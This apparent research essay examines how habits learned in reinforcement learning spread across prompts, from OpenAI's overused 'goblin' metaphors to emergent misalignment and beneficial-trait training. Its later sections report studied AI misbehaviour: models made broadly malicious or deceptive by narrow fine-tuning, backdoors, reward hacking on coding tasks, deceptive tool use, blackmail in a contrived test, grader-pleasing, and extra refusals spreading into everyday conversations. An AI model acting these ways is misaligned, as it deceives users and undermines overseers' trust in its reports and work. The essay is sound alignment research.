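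The experiment also measured how much training on one type of answer raised the probability of others. By that measure, answers written by ChatGPT were all very similar, whatever they meant. This suggests that a shared style can be enough for one answer to affect another. But the model was trained to imitate answers, and a style might spread differently when it is rewarded.

### A model with two weights

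A model with only two weights shows what equal growth implies. Let the shared weight s affect the word "goblin" on every prompt, and let the Nerdy weight n affect it only under the Nerdy prompt. The log-odds of the word, ln(p / (1 − p)), are then

with the Nerdy prompt: a + s + n

without it: b + s

The constants a and b are the starting levels, which can be far apart. With the Nerdy prompt, the gradient of the log-odds is (1, 1), because both weights contribute. Without it, the gradient is (1, 0). The inner product of these two gradients is 1, and the inner product of the Nerdy gradient with itself is 2, so an update under the Nerdy prompt moves the log-odds without the prompt half as much as it moves the log-odds with it.

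If training adds 0.5 to each weight, the log-odds rise by 1 with the Nerdy prompt and by 0.5 without it. The odds of the word grow by a factor of e^1, or 2.7, in the first case and e^0.5, or 1.6, in the second. For a rare word, odds and probability are almost the same, so mentions grow by about these factors too. Other ways of dividing the same total change give different results:

| Part of the change in the shared weight | Growth with the Nerdy prompt | Growth without it |
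|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times | No growth |
| Half | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Nine-tenths | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| All | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |

In OpenAI's training samples, the habit grew nearly equally with and without the Nerdy prompt, which means that nearly all the change went into weights that the model uses in both conditions. The gap between the two conditions therefore has to come from their starting levels.

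A gradient step can divide the change unevenly. If the internal feature behind the shared weight is three times as strong as the one that the Nerdy prompt switches on, the shared weight changes three times as much. Each unit of that change also has three times the effect, so the shared weight accounts for nine-tenths of the growth. Equal growth is therefore expected in a network where the features common to all prompts are much stronger than those that distinguish one prompt from another.

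### Whether real networks look like this

Part of the model's last layer carries a rewarded word over to prompts where it was never rewarded. This part holds a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and the model scores a word by taking the inner product of its list with the features of the text so far. Rewarding an answer that contains "goblin" moves that word's list toward the features of the text before it. Suppose the features of different contexts are equal in magnitude and as similar as those of unrelated texts in one of Tomihari's models. Then a change that adds 1 to the word's score in one context adds about 0.61 in a typical other context, which multiplies its odds there by about 1.8. Tomihari also found that the last layer approached its final values sooner during reinforcement learning than any other part of the network.

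This happens to every word in a rewarded answer, but common words appear in both good and bad answers, so most of their gains and losses should cancel. A word that appears mainly in high-scoring answers would keep its gains. That would explain why a reward for playfulness made the model mention a particular creature more often.

When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found that other creatures were overused too, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A boost to a single word therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The habit seems to have been mentioning creatures when making comparisons.

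The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes a small test, made before OpenAI published its explanation, that points the same way. The author asked several GPT models, ten times each, for a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did, although they had the more conspicuous habit. The author took the results as evidence against an artifact of preference training. They count against a general increase in the word's probability, but not against a learned habit of using creature metaphors, because a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. The author also asked each model an open question about fantasy and adventure ten times, but ten tries would miss a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred about 90% of the time.

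In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalized surprisingly far from their training data. In many of these cases, the training essentially added a constant steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's internal state toward some general concept on every input. Such a change would spread a manner of speaking as well as particular words. Training a steering vector directly produced the same generalization.

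Constant vectors were enough even for backdoors, where the training data show a behavior only when a trigger is present, so one would expect the model to learn to check for the trigger. In the two-weight model, a constant vector corresponds to having only the shared weight. The models in this study were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning that updates all of a model's weights.

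### What can keep a habit in its place

Models learn to behave differently under different prompts, as chatbots must to be useful. The transfer view therefore needs to explain why some habits appear only on the kinds of prompts where developers rewarded them.

One reason is that training on other prompts works against the habit. Li and colleagues ran a variant of their multiplication experiment in which the network started out about equally likely to give a particular wrong answer on each of the 64 problems. When the verifier accepted that answer on half the problems and rejected it on the rest, training still suppressed it. When the verifier accepted it on every problem, nothing opposed it, and it became much more common at the higher of two learning rates.

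By the same logic, a reward that doesn't depend on whether an answer mentions goblins leaves the transferred habit unchanged. A reward that disfavors goblins lowers the shared weight. In the two-weight example, lowering the shared weight by 0.5 returns ordinary answers to their starting level, but goblins remain 1.6 times as likely as at the start under the Nerdy prompt, so the habit becomes specific to that prompt. OpenAI does not report how its other rewards treated creature words, but the growth in their use without the Nerdy prompt suggests that those rewards did little to discourage it.

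The wording of the training prompt also affects which habits spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed both habits on unrelated prompts. When the team added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

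Whether an added prompt limits the spread of a habit depends on what it leads the model to expect. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which can lead to harmful behavior on other subjects, a system prompt that described the flaw in the code limited the wider effect, but a similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention the flaw did not. In another experiment, they first taught a model to associate names with habits, such as "Alice" with capital letters. A system prompt that relied on such an association could limit the habit's spread only if the model had already learned the association.

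Their explanation is that a habit the prompt already accounts for is less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. This fits Ren and Sutherland's analysis. In supervised fine-tuning, the update from an example is driven by the difference between the answer given and the probabilities the model already assigns. If the prompt has made Spanish nearly certain, training on a Spanish answer does little to make the model favor Spanish more.

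In the passages OpenAI quotes, the Nerdy prompt calls for playfulness and an appreciation of strangeness but doesn't mention creatures. If Tan and colleagues are right, playfulness should have been mostly limited to the prompt that called for it, while mentions of goblins should have spread more easily to other prompts. Nobody has tested this on the goblins, and Tan and colleagues worked with imitation, not rewards.

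### How much of the habit reached other users

The training samples suggest that the habit spread almost completely, but usage figures that OpenAI published for each ChatGPT personality suggest that it spread less completely. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

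Mentions grew about 40 times under Nerdy and 1.6 times under Default. In the two-weight model, the shared weight would account for only about 13% of the change under Nerdy. If most of the other answers came from the Default personality, the gap under GPT-5.2 was only about threefold, so much of the 78-fold gap would be new.

The training comparison follows one model as it learns, while the usage figures compare two released models that also differ in other parts of their training. Users who chose Nerdy may also have asked for different things, and later training may have removed some of the habit from default answers. The training comparison is better evidence that something carried over, because the habit became more common in both conditions together as the model learned. The usage figures are more relevant to what users noticed, and in those figures the habit appeared largely under the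 prompt on which OpenAI had rewarded it.

The order of the personalities fits the idea that transfer depends on similarity. Quirky and Friendly sound closer to Nerdy than Professional does, so their prompts probably put the network into a more similar state, and updates made under Nerdy would affect them more. These personalities may instead have had their own rewards that also favored whimsy, but OpenAI names only the Nerdy reward as the source.

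### Transfer during training and reuse of outputs afterward

OpenAI's explanation also includes the reuse of training data, which can spread a habit without any transfer between prompts. Some of the rewarded playful answers mention a creature, so creatures become more common in the model's rollouts, the answers it produces during training. Fine-tuning a model on some of those rollouts makes it more likely to mention creatures, so its own rollouts contain more of them.

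The next model can still learn to associate goblins with the Nerdy prompt if the examples keep that prompt, but if the prompt is removed, the model learns to include goblins in ordinary answers, even if its weights perfectly separate the conditions with and without the prompt.

The steady rise that OpenAI observed alongside the Nerdy mentions points to transfer rather than reuse. If reuse were responsible, one would expect a jump when a model trains on the collected outputs.

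The evidence for GPT-5.5 favors reuse but does not exclude transfer. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, which would have shown how much they contributed.

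In the meantime, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking had already dropped in mid-March, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. That drop did not require changing the weights, because retiring the personality removed the prompt that accounted for two-thirds of them.

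Later preference training can strengthen a habit even if no preference pair rewards it. Ren and Sutherland found that when DPO lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. Over eight rounds of DPO on the same data, the log-probability of the models' top choices rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-probability of the target answers rose during supervised fine-tuning. A habit that is already the model's most likely choice, such as opening with a heading, could grow this way. Mentions of goblins are too rare in ordinary answers for the effect to explain much of their spread there.

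### How far the goblin case reaches

All the central figures come from OpenAI's account of its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the training comparison. The comparison is also observational. OpenAI saw mentions rise in both conditions but describes no matching run without the Nerdy reward, so another change in the same training could have caused both increases. A supporter of the shared-reward view could suggest that a general reward favored whimsy regardless of the prompt. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out from the others, but the audit gives a figure only for that reward.

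Goblins are also unusually easy to study, because a computer can count them and they rarely belong in an answer. Elaboration is harder to study, because it involves thousands of small choices about what to include and the right amount depends on the question. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed research on overused words such as "delve", describe preference training as a plausible cause but say the exact mechanism is unsettled. They also found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The case for transfer is therefore strongest for particular strings of text, such as the wrong products in Li and colleagues' experiment and the goblins.

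Finally, OpenAI's two conditions differ in system prompt, not in the kind of task. A user can ask the same question about black holes with or without the Nerdy personality, and the network will do mostly the same computation either way. A request for a story and a request for a boiling point have less in common, so their gradients probably overlap less and a habit should transfer less between them. The storytelling experiment by Yu and colleagues did cross from one task to another, but it had no control.

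## The view that training shapes a general character, not separate habits

Supporters of the third view conclude that training on narrow examples can change a trait, such as honesty, or a whole persona, meaning a character made up of many traits. Either change then affects how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Their evidence includes experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice. These behaviors have little in common except that the same sort of person might do both. By contrast, a model that mentions goblins under one system prompt and then under another is repeating the same habit in a new setting.

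This is still policy transfer, but on this view general traits transfer rather than separate habits. The claim is testable because, if it is true, behaviors that look quite different should become more or less common together when they express the same trait.

### From insecure code to general misbehavior

The idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the resulting models said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, with the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen models. In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict this result, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is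 Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026).

Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study from June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers to medical questions. As expected, its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on a set of alignment questions outside medicine also fell, by 0.46.

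Experiments on models' internal states provide evidence that a persona lies behind such changes. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, Miles Wang and others at OpenAI found in 2025 that certain directions in a model's internal state correspond to toxic or adversarial characters. When they pushed the state along one of these directions, the model misbehaved more on many kinds of task. Tom Dupré la Tour then found that fine-tuning on bad advice had suppressed features connected with explaining and giving advice. Switching those features back on could make the model behave well again. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and several behaviors changed as a result. But they don't establish how much of the change in an ordinary training run passes through such features.

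Researchers at Anthropic have turned this into a general account, the persona selection model. A model that has learned to predict human writing can imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Suppose two characters would both write the insecure code in the training data, one who is malicious in everything and one who is malicious only when programming. The examples fit both equally well, so whichever character the model assigned a higher probability before this training remains more probable. Human writing presumably contains far more characters of the first kind, so training on insecure code could make the model malicious in other tasks too.

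*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists persona selection as one of seven possible reasons why a trait can survive after developers remove the training examples that show it. Engels and Nanda studied two odd behaviors of Google's Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, and traced most of the effect to the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the behavior, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Nobody knows what in the answers carried the behavior.

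### Why a general change may be easier to learn

A model trained only on bad medical advice also learns to behave badly in other domains. Soligo and colleagues asked why it doesn't learn only the narrow behavior. An earlier update on the project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they produced the narrow version by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's behavior in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The network can therefore represent the narrow behavior, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found the general one more stable and more efficient.

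The two-weight model used for the goblins shows what efficiency could mean here. Suppose the second weight now affects only medical prompts, the feature behind the shared weight is again three times as strong, and training must raise the log-odds of bad medical advice by 4. If only the medical weight changes, it has to rise by 4. The smallest change that achieves this raises the shared weight by 1.2 and the medical weight by 0.4, since 3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 4. Its total size is √(1.2² + 0.4²), or about 1.3, less than a third of the medical-only change. It also raises the log-odds of bad advice on every other subject by 3.6. A penalty on changes outside medicine discourages large changes to the shared weight, so training has to rely on the medical weight instead.

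A very small change to a real model can be enough to produce the general effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, on nine of the model's layers.

It is less obvious why general malice should also do better at the medical task itself. A LessWrong comment on the update suggests that a model with a narrow solution has to recognize which prompts are medical and incurs a large penalty when it fails. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the training answer. Suppose a generally malicious model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average penalty of 0.105. A narrowly malicious model does the same on 99% of medical prompts but fails to recognize the other 1%, where it gives the bad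 answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average penalty is 0.173, about 65% higher.

This part of the argument applies poorly to preference training. If a reward model gave one point for each bad answer, the same two models would average 0.90 and 0.89 points, so dropping the distinction between medical and other prompts would gain little. The argument from efficiency applies better, since gradient steps favor strong shared features under either kind of training.

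*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. None of them made the model better behaved elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well, as one would expect if the narrow solution is harder to reach than the general one. But measurements of emergent misalignment are sensitive to test details. In *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a study of two Qwen models, lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured amount. The paper attributes to this sensitivity much of a disagreement over whether harmless training data prevent the effect.

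### Rewarding good traits instead of bad ones

Most of this evidence comes from training models to imitate harmful examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead tested the view by rewarding good behavior. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility, which means remaining open to correction and shutdown. They also listed twelve domains, from health and law to mathematics and creative writing. They gave a language model a description of one trait and one domain, and it wrote a realistic conversation in which behaving well was hard, along with criteria for grading the reply. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim and doesn't invent another source.

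These conversations made up 5% of the training mix, and the rest was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406.

The team then ran 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

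Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning can shift a model's traits regardless of what it is meant to teach, so the choice of control matters. As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. The control did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. This comparison is close to the clean test described earlier, and it rules out exposure to difficult conversations alone as the cause of the improvement.

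### From health conversations to computer code

The most informative run used conversations about health alone. These again made up 5% of the mix, and the baseline had standard data in their place. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, significantly on 14, and was significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. They write in their shorter account of the study that the result at first surprised them.

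| Evaluation (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The coding result matters most because the training and the test have so little in common. Conversations about symptoms share few words with programming tasks and give the model no test results to fake. If the same disposition affects behavior in both, it may be a willingness to admit failure. An assistant gives up the appearance of success both when it retracts a medical claim it can't support and when it reports that a task can't be done. One of the study's examples of reward hacking fits this reading. The models were asked to improve a classifier, but the supplied tests required only a high score.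 The baseline proposed code that returned a fixed high score, while the trait-trained model proposed training a real classifier.

The run does not settle how this happened. Both models also trained on the standard data, and if those data contained tasks that rewarded cheating, the health conversations may have slowed the learning of a bad habit instead of teaching a good one. The health-only run has no matching control, because the control with a helpfulness reward used the conversations from all twelve domains. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs, so some differences may have nothing to do with character. For instance, the model trained on all twelve domains also beat its baseline by 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark. Careful habits might help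 with both, or one training run might have gone better than the other.

The size of the coding effect also depends on how one measures it. In a separate check of whether monitors could detect misbehavior, the model trained on all twelve domains misbehaved on impossible coding tasks almost as often as the baseline did (47.3% versus 49.7%).

### Tool use, and how much of the gain is refusal

Deceptive tool use is another case where the training and the test look different. The trait conversations did not explicitly reward good behavior with tools, yet the misbehavior rate was 67.8% for the model trained on all twelve domains, compared with 91.3% for the baseline. The trained model also refused more often, in 30.6% of cases against 14.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still had a higher alignment score, 0.122 against 0.050,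 but both scores were low.

On two other tests, the gain disappears when refusals are excluded. The score for avoiding scheming went from 0.549 to 0.551, and the score for not deceiving in written reasoning went from 0.613 to 0.610. The gain remains on the test for cheating on impossible coding tasks, where refusals fell from 3.4% to 1.7% and the score among the remaining cases rose from 0.145 to 0.364.

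Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals can't explain the overall result, since scores among non-refusals rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 test the traits the model was trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 is 0.06. These figures may understate the improvement, because the trained model may have refused in the cases where the baseline behaved worst. Even so, part of what spread appears to be caution. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, where caution is less welcome.

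### Whether one trait lies behind the tests

If a single character governed all these behaviors, a model that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107. Chance alone would rarely give more than 0.03, so the evaluations have a little in common. If the correlation came entirely from one factor that affected every evaluation equally, that factor would explain about 11% of the differences between models on each test. After the team removed the part of each score that went with general ability, the correlation was 0.063. Even EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, did not correlate strongly with each other.

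The average hid some clusters. The single pattern that best summarized the scores accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. A defender of the view can fairly reply that released models differ in dozens of ways, which would obscure a common trait, whereas the training experiment changed one thing. The experiment supports the claim that a reward can change many behaviors at once, but the correlations make it hard to believe that a single "good character" trait controls them all. Several partly independent dispositions would fit the data better.

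A rival account does without character. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, point out that a trait can spread because it happens to occur in rewarded answers, much as long tails can spread among birds because they go along with fitness. They show that the change in a trait's average level in one training step follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

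change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 40% of answers contain a caveat and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. Then 48% of answers contain one, and the covariance is 0.08, whether or not anyone meant to reward caveats.

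Soubki and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. In different runs, the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time. When later tested with wrong hints, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every one. These models had often been rewarded for following the hint, which is a simpler description of their behavior than saying they had become sycophantic.

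This is a useful warning against reading a personality into every side effect. But it doesn't replace the trait view, because the equation is an identity that holds whatever causes the probabilities to change. In the health-only experiment, one would calculate ω for answers to coding prompts. Honest answers to those prompts became more likely even though no health conversation contained any code, and the equation doesn't explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which comes closer to answering that question.

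Another possibility is that the model learned to write in a way that graders like. The training rewarded replies that met written criteria, and several of the evaluations use written criteria too. A model that has learned to add caveats and describe its own uncertainty might score better on many of them without being more honest. The control model learned to satisfy a helpfulness grader and showed no gain, which is evidence against the broadest version of this idea. But truthfulness graders and safety graders might still reward the same cautious phrases. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user data, but by only 3.6 points on average.

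A model might even have learned to care about pleasing the grader for its own sake, which would be a separate trait and not a beneficial one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training a model on invented documents in which its grader favors one thing and another authority, such as users or the law, favors something else, then observing which of the two the model tries to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model trained with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the original effect. Running the test on a model trained for beneficial traits would help distinguish honesty from a tendency to please the grader.

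Resistance to harmful prompts and later harmful training is some evidence that training changed a model's general character rather than separate habits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues added a prompt that called for misleading medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not just become less responsive to prompts in general. After later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on the alignment questions fell by 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and any long training with rewards might have had the same effect.

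The first open replication, *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien could not use OpenAI's data, so they wrote their own conversations and used them to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO. The main findings held for this model, which improved in domains left out of the training and on alignment benchmarks, and resisted harmful persona prompts better. The effects were much weaker on two models from other developers, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations were not good enough to teach these two models anything, and that newer models have less room to improve.

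Both reasons are plausible, and harder conversations would test them. A third possible reason is that the result depends on a model's earlier training, as it should if training selects among characters the model can already play. Both clear successes so far involve models from OpenAI, and a general law about rewards and character would have to hold for other developers' models too.

### Whether elaboration behaves like a trait

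This view is easiest to support for honesty and malice. People who lie about one thing often lie about others, and human writing reflects this. Similarly, a person who is malicious only when writing Python is rare. But style commonly varies with the occasion, and a novelist who writes lush descriptions may send two-line emails. The argument from personas therefore gives little reason to expect that rewarding elaborate stories will also produce elaborate factual answers. The model could just as well learn the persona of a writer who adapts their style to each task.

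The argument from efficiency predicts the opposite, because it depends only on which internal features are strong and shared between prompts, not on which characters are plausible. If answers of every kind draw on a common feature for length or detail, the most efficient way to lengthen stories will lengthen other answers too. Both arguments predict that malice will spread widely, so the experiments on emergent misalignment cannot show which is right. They disagree about elaboration, so style is a better test of the theory than misbehavior.

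In the storytelling experiment by Yu and colleagues, unsupported claims became more common in the model's summaries after it was rewarded for stories, but not in its answers to questions about documents. If the training had given the model the character of a storyteller, it should have embellished its answers too. This suggests that the habit depends more on the type of task than on a general character.

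Jagadeesh and colleagues came close to testing style directly. One of their fifteen traits, "dense usefulness", means packing practical value into a short answer that suits its audience, and another includes condensing help into a form the user can apply immediately. Both were in the training data for all twelve domains, but neither was among the seven traits the team measured separately. To test whether brevity spreads as widely as honesty appears to have, researchers could reward concision only in health conversations, then count the words in the model's summaries and in its explanations of code.

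## The view that skills spread widely but style stays close to what was rewarded

Supporters of the fourth view would predict that rewarding concision in health conversations barely shortens a model's explanations of code. They hold that training improves reasoning and other skills on many kinds of task, while tone, length and format change mainly on prompts similar to those where developers rewarded the change. Careful reasoning helps with a proof, a program or a travel plan, so practice on one should help with the others, but no single length or tone suits all three.

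Most of the evidence comes from multi-task reinforcement learning, in which researchers use rewards to train a model on one or more kinds of task and then test it on several. This evidence supports the claim about skills better than the claim about style.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without chat training, and trained each copy with PPO on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chatbot requests. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the answers.

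| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Median AlpacaEval answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 668 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 434–440 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 400 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 434–440 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 528 |
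| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 665 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 729 |

The first two scores are percentages of problems solved. The AlpacaEval score is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another language model.

Training on chat improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did (79.2% versus 79.8%), even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on the mathematics problems, which included almost no programming, raised the coding score as much as chat training did.

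The chat scores varied far more. Mathematics training with a verifier reached 29.9%, less than half the score from chat training. Both the prompts and the reward contributed to this gap. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the chat score by 4.4 points when training used mathematics problems and by 12.7 points when it used web questions. Some of what the reward model favored on science questions must therefore have carried over to chat, so style does not stay strictly where developers reward it. It seems to carry over better when the two kinds of prompt have more in common.

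Yin and colleagues found the same contrast between skills and chat scores with Qwen3-8B-Base. With two smaller reward models, chat training reached about 54% on AlpacaEval, still well above any run that used only a verifier.

### What the gains consist of

The mathematics gains come more from better reasoning than from better formatting. In the four runs that Yin and colleagues analyzed, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Even before training, only 1.8% of problems had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer.

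Much of this improvement may come from doing more reliably what the base model could already do. On 90 problems from AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, the base model solved 7.7% on a single attempt and the chat-trained model solved 11.7%, a relative increase of about 50%. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model solved 33.3% at least once and the chat-trained model solved 36.7%, a relative increase of only about 10%. If training mostly improves reliability, it is less surprising that the subject of the prompts matters so little.

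One result seems to count against the fourth view. Training with a verifier on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, although the verifier did not reward anything about conversation. If conversational habits appeared mainly on prompts like those where they were rewarded, the score should hardly have changed.

The likely explanation is that the base model lacked the basics of answering a request. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, a quarter of its answers ran to the 4,096-token limit, but only 3.2% did after mathematics training with a verifier. Learning to finish an answer would help in any conversation. An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already chat, fits this explanation. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 35.1%. The two kinds of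 training again improved mathematics by similar amounts, though only by three or four points.

A more serious problem for the view is that chat scores measure style poorly. Judges on these benchmarks also reward answers that show a better understanding of the request or give better advice. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model led the mathematics-trained one by 15.2 points, and it still led by 14.2 after a statistical correction for length and Markdown formatting. Length and formatting therefore explain little of the gap, which may instead reflect a skill that did not spread from mathematics to chat. Testing whether elaboration spreads requires a more direct measure than a chat score.

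### Whether chat training lengthens mathematics answers

Answer lengths can test whether style spreads from one task to another. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model's median answer was 729 tokens, 1.8 times the 400-token median of the model trained on mathematics with the same reward model. If chat training had taught a general habit of writing more, the chat-trained model's mathematics answers should have grown too.

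Mathematics answers grew little, if at all, after chat training. The median MATH500 answer was 466 tokens for the base model and between 433 and 557 for every trained model, so chat training could have lengthened the median answer by at most 20%. No two trained models' medians differed by more than 29%. In an earlier version of the paper, Yin and colleagues also found that a chat-trained model gave shorter answers than the base model on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

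This is the best evidence that style stays local, but the test was easy to pass. The MATH500 instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, which indicated the kind of answer expected. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed gives no such cue. The chat prompts also included around 220 on mathematics and statistics, where the reward model could have discouraged padding. Yu and colleagues' storytelling model was trained without summaries, and its summaries did get longer. Summaries are also closer to stories than solved equations are, because summaries and stories are both prose whose length the writer chooses.

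It is harder to say how much chat training lengthened chat answers relative to the base model. The median rose by only 9% on AlpacaEval, from 668 tokens, but by 58% on Arena-Hard, from 613 to 970 tokens. The base model often fails to stop, which makes it an awkward baseline, so comparisons between trained models are more informative.

The experiment was also limited to models with three to eight billion parameters and to tests that used single-turn answers, with no agentic tasks. Yin and colleagues left out the KL penalty, and including it might have reduced the spread of skills, style or both.

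### Training on both kinds of prompt

Developers want one model that can do mathematics and hold a conversation. A model trained on the simplest mixture, half mathematics and half chat under one reward model, lost almost no performance in mathematics and scored 54.0% on AlpacaEval.

Yin and colleagues then kept this mixture but scored the mathematics half with a verifier. The MATH500 score rose from 78.6% to 81.0%, but a repeat of the original run with another random seed had reached 80.6%, so the gain could be noise. The AlpacaEval score fell from 54.0% to 46.5%, which is less likely to be noise because the repeat had scored 52.5%. The chat prompts and their reward model were the same in both versions, so the change in how the researchers rewarded mathematics seems to have affected chat.

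There are two plausible reasons. On mathematics problems, the reward model may have taught a way of answering that also helped in chat, which would be policy transfer. Or the chat half may have lost influence because the team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. A run with the smaller scores on both halves would help to tell these explanations apart.

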